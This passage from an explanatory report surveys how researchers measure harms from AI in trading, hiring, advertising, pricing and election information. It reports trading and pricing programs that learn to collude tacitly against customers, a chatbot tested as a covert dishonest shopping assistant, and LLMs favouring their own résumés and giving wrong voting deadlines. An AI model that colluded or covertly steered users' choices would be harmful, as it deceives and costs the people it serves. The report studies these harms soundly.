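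Collusion is stranger, because it can arise between programs that never communicate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset's value. Each learned by trial and error through Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation:

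new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is how much weight the program gives to its latest experience, and ρ is how much weight it gives to future profits. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. In the simulations, the programs learned to trade less aggressively on their information than competitors should, and so made higher profits. Prices also reflected less of that information.

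Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe two ways in which this happens. In one, there is little random trading, so a program can infer from the price that a rival has traded aggressively. It then trades aggressively too, which wipes out the rival's gain. Over many rounds, the programs learn to hold back. This resembles a price-fixing agreement enforced by threats, though no one has made an agreement.

When there is a lot of random trading, a flaw in how the programs learn makes them trade cautiously. Suppose an aggressive trade earns $10 on average and a cautious one $8, and a program has estimated both correctly. It then loses $30 on an aggressive trade. If α is 0.1 and we ignore future profits, its estimate for aggressive trades falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = $6. The program now prefers the cautious trade and seldom tries the aggressive one again, so the low estimate is rarely corrected. An estimate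 that is too high does get corrected, because the program keeps choosing that action and updating the estimate with the results. If every program makes this kind of error, they all end up trading cautiously.

A simulation is not evidence that this happens in live markets, where there are many more participants, firms change their programs, and a human trader may spot an opportunity that the programs have given up on. The simulation does show that a regulator cannot rule out collusion by searching for messages between traders. The same difficulty arises when retailers or landlords let software set their prices. A better test would be to examine how rivals trade when one firm switches its program off, for example during a technical fault. If they had been holding back in response to that program, their trading should change in a way that ordinary competition would not predict.

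### What regulators can see

To run that test, a regulator would need to know which orders came from which program. Financial regulators mostly have much cruder information. Bowen and colleagues put the share of financial firms using AI at 75% to 80%, based on surveys by the Bank of England and the consulting firm McKinsey. About half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used. Such surveys can measure how widely AI is used, but not how many customers it has harmed or whether two banks' programs would sell at the same moment.

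The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the large economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in tracking AI use. It said they lacked comparable data and shared definitions, and found it difficult to see how far banks depend on the same few suppliers. The Bank of England had warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models could take the same positions and make a shock worse. A regulator that doesn't know which firms use which model cannot tell how closely a market resembles the example of the ten funds.

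Companies also have trouble keeping track of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues consulted people who work on AI risk, those in banking, insurance and payments were the most aware of the gap in monitoring. Some compliance teams in these industries relied on news links that coworkers passed around.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the British parliament criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that it said exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called for stress tests designed around AI. The Bank could give several firms the same hypothetical market shock, have them run it through the programs they actually use, and compare the resulting orders. This would help the Bank find out whether the firms would all try to sell the same assets before they did so with real money, and the firms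 would not have to reveal their models to each other.

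## Finding harm in hiring, advertising and pricing

An applicant whom hiring software ranks near the bottom usually gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. She doesn't know whether a program read her application, and she can't see how it scored the other candidates. Someone who sees an advert beside a chatbot's answer, or a higher price in a shopping app, is in much the same position. The company holds the records needed for a comparison, so outsiders mostly have to rely on audit studies.

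### Language models as recruiters

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matched applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did the same with 14 language models. For each of 6,006 American postings for entry-level jobs, they made four pairs of candidates, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to say yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate.

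GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine favoured Black ones. The largest gap in favour of Black candidates was 3.01 percentage points, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A separate test compared men with women. The table shows some of the results.

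| Model | Racial gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 in favour of white candidates | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black candidates | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black candidates | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Not significant | Not significant |

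In an earlier experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, employers favoured white-sounding names by 1.6 percentage points. The newer models look less biased against Black applicants than that, but the gaps are hard to interpret without knowing what share of candidates were approved. A two-point gap matters much more if 6% of candidates get an interview than if 80% do. The models were also free to approve everyone, whereas an employer with ten interview slots has to rank people, and small preferences matter more near the cut-off.

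The "reversal" that Gao and colleagues describe also rests on a single model from 2023. They suspect that companies' later training methods caused it, but they did not test this. A preference for Black candidates or women harms people too. If an employer put 10,000 such pairs through Llama 3.1 8B, about 300 more Black than white candidates would get an interview, despite identical qualifications.

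An audit that changes only names will miss other kinds of unfairness. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves to ones written by people or other models, even when the quality is the same. In simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Applicants can't know which model an employer uses, so who gets this advantage is largely luck.

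### Recruiters who take advice from AI

Employers often answer such findings by saying that a person makes the final decision. How well this protects candidates depends on whether that person notices bad advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between candidates with help from a simulated AI system. With no advice or unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races about equally often. When the system favoured one group, they followed its advice up to 90% of the time.

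Professional recruiters in Denmark did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex's software, which is not generative AI, recommends candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs by predicting how well each CV matches the job. Recruiters can skip the recommendations. The software's recommendations were less balanced between equally qualified men and women than the lists recruiters made on their own. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates.

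Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, which may explain much of the difference from the American experiment. The recruiters also chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how difficult the job looked, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed from the start. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, and Kaya works there. A trial that showed the recommendations for a random half of jobs would settle most of these uncertainties.

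The best evidence that AI can improve hiring comes from two such trials. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a language model that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report on their skills. In the first trial, 1,108 applicants for real technical jobs took the interview, and the researchers randomly chose whose reports the recruiters would see. In the final interview, hiring managers who didn't know which group a candidate came from passed 46% of those shortlisted with a report and 29% of those shortlisted without one.

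The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 34 points. In the second trial, which built the AI interview into an ordinary hiring process with 34,493 applicants, the difference was 20 points and the interval includes zero. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, which sells the interviews. The trials also used passing an interview as a proxy for job performance, which they did not measure.

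The burden of AI interviews falls on applicants. About three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview never completed it. If half of the 34,493 applicants were invited, those who completed it spent around 2,500 hours on interviews for one junior post. Aka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Avery and colleagues with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the number who continued by about 53%, and the requirement deterred women and the most qualified applicants most. An audit of the interview scores could find no difference between men's and women's scores and still miss the women who left because of the interview.

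### Mobley v. Workday

A major lawsuit over hiring software shows how hard it is to prove harm afterwards, even when a court can demand records. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. The court dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group.

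In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this step (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 the court let claims under Californian law go ahead (Hoff, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, 2026). The plaintiffs also argue that the tools penalise disabled people by using medical leave and gaps in employment (HR Dive, 2026). In September they asked the court to certify the case as a class action, which could cover millions of people.

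Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that employers decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over do not include it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

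A long run of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that Workday's recruiting system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get none. Real chances vary from person to person, so the true share is probably much higher.

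One of Workday's arguments is no stronger. Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look the same whether or not the feature made rejection more likely. A useful test would compare how often all of an employer's older and younger applicants advanced before and after the employer switched the feature on. Where birth dates are missing, analysts could estimate age from graduation years.

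### New York City's audit law

New York City has tried to get such comparisons published without a lawsuit. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor divides the tool's selection rate for each sex and racial group by the rate for the group selected most often. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

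*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule people's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions.

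For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 published audits, which covered about 2% of America's 500 largest companies. Just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit used scores from a random number generator instead of real applicants' scores, which would make almost any tool look fair.

Missing data was the most common problem, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that the example above had included another 50 people who were all women but had not stated their sex. The women's ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and 1.2 if it selected them all. Under worst-case assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the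 figure would be 28%.

The city has hardly enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". City officials examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same documents. Three-quarters of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Even full compliance would not have helped Mobley with his age or disability claims, because the audits cover only race and sex.

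### Adverts in chatbots

OpenAI began showing adverts to some American ChatGPT users in early 2026 and extended them to Europe months later. The company says it labels the adverts, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let advertisers influence what ChatGPT writes. The greater worry is that a chatbot could recommend a product because someone has paid for it, while appearing to give neutral advice.

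In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no adverts, labelled adverts or unlabelled adverts included in its answers. Participants struggled to notice the adverts and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the adverts, they found them manipulative and intrusive. Asking users is therefore a poor way to find out whether a chatbot has shown them adverts.

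Hidden promotion can also change what people choose. In a behavioural experiment reported in *Experimental evidence that conversational AI can steer consumer behavior without detection*, Werner and colleagues (2024) showed that a chatbot can shift people's preferences between products. The experiment tested what a dishonest shopping assistant could do, not the effect of ChatGPT's labelled adverts. A changed choice is also not necessarily a harm, since the sponsored product may be just as good.

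To measure the harm, researchers would need to know whether people paid more or got something worse than they would have without the adverts. OpenAI could withhold adverts from a random group of users and, with users' consent, compare what both groups bought, paid and returned. Adding a third group that used an ordinary search engine would test the claim that chatbots save shoppers time and money. Researchers would then have to weigh any losses against the value of a free service to people who can't afford a subscription.

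### Conversations that reach advertisers

Advertising companies can also learn what people discuss with chatbots. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, Stony Brook University, 2027) tested the websites of 42 chat services in May 2026. The researchers opened accounts, typed the same few questions into each general service and searched the outgoing traffic for the text. Trackers, small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do, received conversation titles from 21 services and users' exact words from nine.

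Much of this is probably accidental. A chat service typically gives each conversation a title that summarises the user's question, and puts it where an ordinary website puts the page title. A tracker built to record which pages people read will therefore also record these summaries, including one about a user's immigration status.

The leaks often identified the user. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or questions, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and eight of those sent both to the same company. Eight of the 17 specialised services for health, law and education also leaked titles. One of them, AI Lawyer, sent the title and email address together to Meta and to ByteDance, which created TikTok. At least one health service passed on a question about anxiety and sleeplessness word for word.

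In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study led by the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined the websites and phone apps of nine leading services. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed material such as titles, questions, links or screenshots to other companies. Some services also let anyone with the link to a conversation open it, so a tracker that received the link could read the whole conversation. Some trackers started only after the user had accepted optional cookies, so refusing those cookies gives some protection.

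The number of services is a poor measure of how many people are affected, because a small study aid counts as much as ChatGPT. Bekos and colleagues tested only websites, from one part of the United States, and accepted all cookies. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question before the last stage of that study. Both teams recorded what data left the browser but could not see what the recipients did with it.

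Researchers could use test accounts to check whether the data lead to further harm. They could discuss debt on one account and gardening on another, then visit the same news and shopping sites from both and see whether the first consistently gets more adverts for expensive loans.

### Different prices for different people

The same method can show whether a shop charges people different prices for the same thing. In personalised pricing, a seller uses information about its customers to charge some more than others. This is easy to confuse with price testing, in which the seller varies prices at random to see what people will pay.

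The best-known recent case was much closer to price testing than to personalised pricing. In late 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers in four American cities to add the same groceries to their baskets on the delivery app Instacart at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. The total for the same basket varied by about 7%. The software behind the prices was not generative AI. Instacart said the prices were random and did not depend on personal data, and it ended the tests within weeks.

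The investigators estimated that such differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year, assuming that one family always got the high prices and another always got the low ones. If prices were assigned at random for each item each week, most of the difference would even out. The high prices should also be compared with the single price that Instacart's shops would otherwise have charged, which may lie between the high and low ones. But the volunteers showed that shoppers can't detect such differences alone, and a company could use the same system to charge more to people in a hurry.

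Personalised prices can help some customers. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers to advertise jobs. They used a randomised price experiment to train a model that set a price for each employer, then tested those prices on new customers. More than 60% of customers were better off than they would have been with the most profitable single price, but customers as a whole were worse off because the rest lost more in total than the majority gained. Since November 2025, New York State has required sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price, but the notice doesn't show what other customers paid.

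### When rivals' prices rise together

Pricing software can also harm customers who all pay the same price, if it leads competing sellers to stop undercutting each other. Researchers have to compare markets to find this harm, because comparing shoppers would not reveal it.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied pricing software at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The stations had to report every price change, but nobody published which of them used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. After adopting the software, stations with competitors nearby raised their margins by about 9% on average, while stations without local competitors did not raise theirs. In markets with only two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did, starting about a year later.

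That pattern is hard to explain if the software only predicts demand better, since a station without competitors would benefit from that too. The delay fits the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, as trading programs did in the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. The main weakness is that the researchers had to guess who used the software and when. The software also predates generative AI, so the result may not apply to shops that let a language model set prices.

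If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in that margin would add about €1.12 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. No driver would notice that or report it to an incident database, but over a million such fill-ups a week, drivers would pay about €58 million more a year.

Landlords' software can raise prices more directly, because competitors may give confidential data to the same supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would have to stop using competitors' recent private data to make these recommendations. RealPage's defenders argue that such software helps landlords fill empty flats by responding faster to the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found some support for this in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, since landlords with pricing software cut rents more than others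 in downturns. But these landlords also raised rents more in booms, and the pattern of rents suggested that those using the same software were partly coordinating. A tenant who benefited from lower rent in a downturn may still have paid more overall, so a fair test has to follow rents through both booms and downturns.

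## Tracing false information from AI to the people who see it

A false claim usually does no harm until someone sees it and believes it, unlike pricing software, which costs every driver who buys fuel. To trace the harm from a false claim, researchers have to follow five steps: a person or program produces the false content, it spreads, people see it, some believe it, and some of those believers act on it.

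| Step | What to measure | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Share of answers, articles or adverts that are false | Anyone who can test the product or collect the material |
| Spread | Shares, reposts and pick-up by other outlets | Mostly social media platforms |
| Exposure | How many people saw it, and who they were | Platforms, AI companies and advertisers |
| Belief | What viewers think, compared with similar people who did not see it | Researchers who run experiments |
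| Action | Votes missed, money lost, treatments refused | Election offices, banks, hospitals |

Suppose a propaganda network publishes 10,000 false posts and 50 people see each one. If 2% of those 500,000 views change someone's mind, and 1% of those people then do something harmful, the network causes 100 harmful acts. If AI doubles the number of posts but the network's followers read no more than before, 25 people see each post and the network still causes 100 harmful acts. Most studies measure only the production of false information, because outsiders can question a chatbot or count adverts without permission.

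### Wrong answers about the news

One of the largest tests of AI assistants on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions were based on what audiences search for, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists who did not know which assistant had written each answer rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

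Raters found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly missing or wrong sources, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. The 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems are more relevant to estimating harm, because raters defined these problems as errors that could materially mislead a reader. For example, when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical programme as fact.

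The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they lose website readers to assistants and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Blind rating reduces the risk of bias, and the project teams rechecked every significant fault. A bigger limitation is that each question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Ordinary users rarely do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors. Nobody rated the broadcasters' own articles on the same scale, so the study can't show whether someone who switches from a news site to a chatbot is worse informed as a result.

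It is also unclear whether assistants are improving. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. But NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Both trends could be real, because NewsGuard asks about falsehoods already in circulation, while the BBC asked ordinary questions.

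### Wrong answers about voting

Voting rules are a better subject for studying harm, because someone given the wrong date can miss the chance to vote. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies disinformation, tested six models on voting in ten American states, in English and Spanish. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) first compiled full answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults in the models' answers, and seven analysts graded each answer as accurate and complete, correct but incomplete, outdated, or wrong.

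In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete and 12% were outdated or wrong, compared with 55% and 18% in Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

Answers with the same grade can differ greatly in the harm they do. Every model answered, in at least one language, that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could void a Pennsylvania postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A voter who believes this will probably just date the envelope carefully. For Arizona, five of the six models gave the deadline for fixing a mismatched signature as five business days after the election, but the rule for 2026 was five calendar days. The deadline was therefore Sunday 8 November, and a voter who trusted the chatbot might have waited until Tuesday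 10 November and lost her vote.

The 12% is probably higher than a typical voter would have encountered in the autumn. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and asked each question only once. They also reached five of the models through an API, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps. OpenAI and Anthropic work with the non-profit Democracy Works on election information, and the June test may not fully reflect any resulting improvements.

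Other tests from the first half of 2026 gave very different results. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports error rates of 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google's AI summaries in autumn 2025, but no errors in 402 responses in early 2026. Part of that improvement reflects a change in format rather than greater accuracy. Google had begun to replace its written summaries of election topics with bare lists of links, which contain hardly anything that could be wrong, and at least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists. ChatGPT's answers could also be accurate but incomplete, since 88.9% of its lists of candidates for governor left someone out.

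The evaluation company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Anthropic replied that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The point about even-handedness addresses bias but not inaccuracy.

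Chatbot error rates of 0%, 12% and 36% within half a year reflect differences between the tests more than between the chatbots. The tests used different questions and different standards for accuracy. In some, a long answer with one wrong detail counts as an error, while in others a short answer that omits half the candidates counts as accurate.

### From a wrong answer to a lost vote

By October, 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections. If all of them had asked about voting rules and 12% had received outdated or wrong answers, that would be about 1% of adults. The true share is probably much lower, because most of them asked about other things. However, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above their search results, and the 8% may leave out people who saw an election answer there but didn't think of it as asking a chatbot.

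Researchers have studied the accuracy of chatbots' answers far more than what people believe after reading them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured belief directly in a series of randomised trials with 2,858 people, described in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these topics using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, and these changes were almost exactly the same size in both groups.

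This is good evidence that chatbots do not generally leave people worse informed than search engines do, at least on well-documented national issues. It is weaker evidence about voting rules, where a model may find only an outdated page. AISI acknowledges that it tested only a handful of models in short sessions in one country.

The last step is unusually easy to measure in the United States, where states record who voted, though not for whom. With consent, researchers could match those records with donated chat histories. But a sample of 2,626 volunteers, the size of the American group whose histories Wang and colleagues studied, would be far too small to detect a difference in turnout. About 210 of the volunteers would have asked about the elections, and perhaps 25 of those would have received a misleading answer.

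An experiment would be more practical. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses. OpenAI could add a link to that site for a random half of the people who ask how to vote and, with their consent, compare how many in each half voted.

### Deliberate campaigns

Researchers rarely know when a propaganda campaign started using AI, so they can seldom compare its output before and after. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia, using nearly 23,000 articles from before and after its operators adopted AI. The site's output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and the articles were as persuasive as before.

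The comparison covers one site and has no control group. The operators might have received more money or hired more people at about the same time, which would also have raised output. The persuasion result comes from a survey experiment that gave participants the articles to read, so it doesn't show how many readers the articles had. If the same people visited DCWeekly and read as many articles as before, the extra output did little additional harm.

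OpenAI's threat reports provide more information about how false claims spread. In October 2026 the company banned accounts behind two campaigns, which Antoniuk (2026) describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

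The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Most followers of a page never see a given post, so the follower count is only a rough upper estimate of how many people saw an article on Facebook. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

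This account comes from OpenAI, which holds the logs, decides which campaigns to disclose, and benefits if readers conclude that it is vigilant and that AI only made old methods a little easier. OpenAI cannot see what the operators did with other companies' models. It did not name the outlets that ran the Iranian articles, so outsiders cannot easily check how far the articles spread.

Some evidence of the impact of influence campaigns comes from reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write for their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says the operators claimed that one of their stories had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. People who need to justify their budget have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI also investigated the campaigns' impact, which makes its account more useful than the operators' reports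 alone.

### AI-made adverts in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns can pay for an audience instead of having to attract one. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The multiple is large mainly because the 2024 total was so small, which works out to less than about $62,000.

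By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 adverts made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Some used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a fabricated monologue.

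None of these figures measures an effect on voters. The $187 million paid for showing the adverts, and campaigns would probably have spent much of it anyway on adverts with actors and ordinary footage. The relevant comparison is therefore between an AI-made advert and the one that would otherwise have filled the same slot. The total also includes both adverts with an artificial sunset behind a candidate, which misleads nobody about anything important, and adverts with a fake confession by an opponent, which might.

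A missing label does not prove deception either. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study of people who make political content in India, found that they often made their use of AI obvious because they wanted to persuade people without the legal risk of deceiving them. To estimate harm, researchers would need to identify the adverts that show someone saying or doing something invented, find out how many viewers thought it was real, and test whether that changed their votes. About 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups, so any effects would be unlikely to cancel out between the parties.

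Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute much of the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws. Researchers could use the differences between these laws. If the same advert ran with a label in one state and without it in a neighbouring state, pollsters could ask viewers in both whether they believed the events in it had happened. They would also have to ask people who had not seen the advert, since voters in the two states may already have held different views.

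### Are the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They pointed out that false content was already plentiful, so AI, which mainly adds to the supply, should change little. In their view, the hard part is getting misinformation in front of people, and demand for it is also limited. Most people see little of it, and the minority who consume a lot do so largely because it suits what they already believe.

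Recent campaigns mostly support the claim about supply. In August 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation built around a supposed community of experts in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the group's website were copies of other people's work. Operators who can fill a website by copying do not need AI to fill it. The doubling of DCWeekly's output shows that AI can increase supply, but not that a shortage of articles had been holding the site back.

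Lower costs could still matter by letting in new competitors. An investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea told Axios that generative AI was cheap enough for many more firms to sell influence services (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Several small operations might reach groups that one large operation would miss.

The claim about distribution has held up better. NPR reports that the campaigns that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. A China-linked effort to stir up anger about American data centres achieved almost nothing, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026). Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes how the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload had a lot of AI-made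 material but little reach, so it emailed its fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate. The fakes would have gained attention even from articles debunking them.

But AI can also help with distribution. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish their articles and prepare pitches to editors, which is how they reached readers. The evidence also comes from detected campaigns, and the most successful campaigns may be the hardest to detect.

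The claim about demand is the least convincing now that so many people use chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about a voting deadline isn't looking for misinformation, and the chatbot gives her its answer directly, so neither limited demand nor limited distribution protects her from a mistake. AISI's trials suggest that such mistakes don't leave people worse informed on average, but the 2023 argument can't explain why, because it is about people who seek out falsehoods.

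Propagandists could use the same route by planting material for chatbots to find, but De la Fuente and colleagues saw no sign that this had worked. The models seldom cited partisan sources and refuted about nine in ten of the misleading claims they were given. Most of these claims concerned well-known controversies that fact-checkers had already covered. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim on a vaguer subject, ballot harvesting (collecting and returning other voters' ballots) in North Carolina.

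Simon, Altay and Mercier therefore seem largely right about covert campaigns. Their argument gives much less reassurance about assistants' own errors, or about campaigns that can afford to pay for an audience.

### Measuring spread without the platforms' data

The claim about distribution is harder to test now that researchers have lost free access to Twitter's data and Meta's CrowdTangle. They have fewer ways to see which accounts and groups shared a fake article. Even CrowdTangle counted only shares and reactions, not how many people had seen a post. Researchers can still count fakes, so they may mistake a growing supply for growing harm.

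Researchers also depend more on reports from companies such as OpenAI, which can see what their users write but must judge how far it spreads mostly from public signs such as likes and replies. The American government has become less able to help. According to Axios, the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA have all cut the offices that worked with companies on foreign influence campaigns. The EU's Digital Services Act may restore some access to platform data, but mainly for studying risks within the EU.

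Researchers can measure exposure without a platform's help by paying volunteers to install software that records what appears in their feeds. The records would also show who saw a false story and what else they were reading. The difficulty is recruiting a large enough panel. If one adult in 1,000 saw a particular fake, that would be about 270,000 Americans, but only about three people in a panel of 3,000.

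## Measuring whether AI changes what people believe and do

A panel of volunteers can show who saw a false story, but not whether the story changed anyone's mind. Researchers test that with persuasion experiments. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as that Britain should build more nuclear power stations, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some of them to a chatbot that argues for the statement and others to one that talks about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again.

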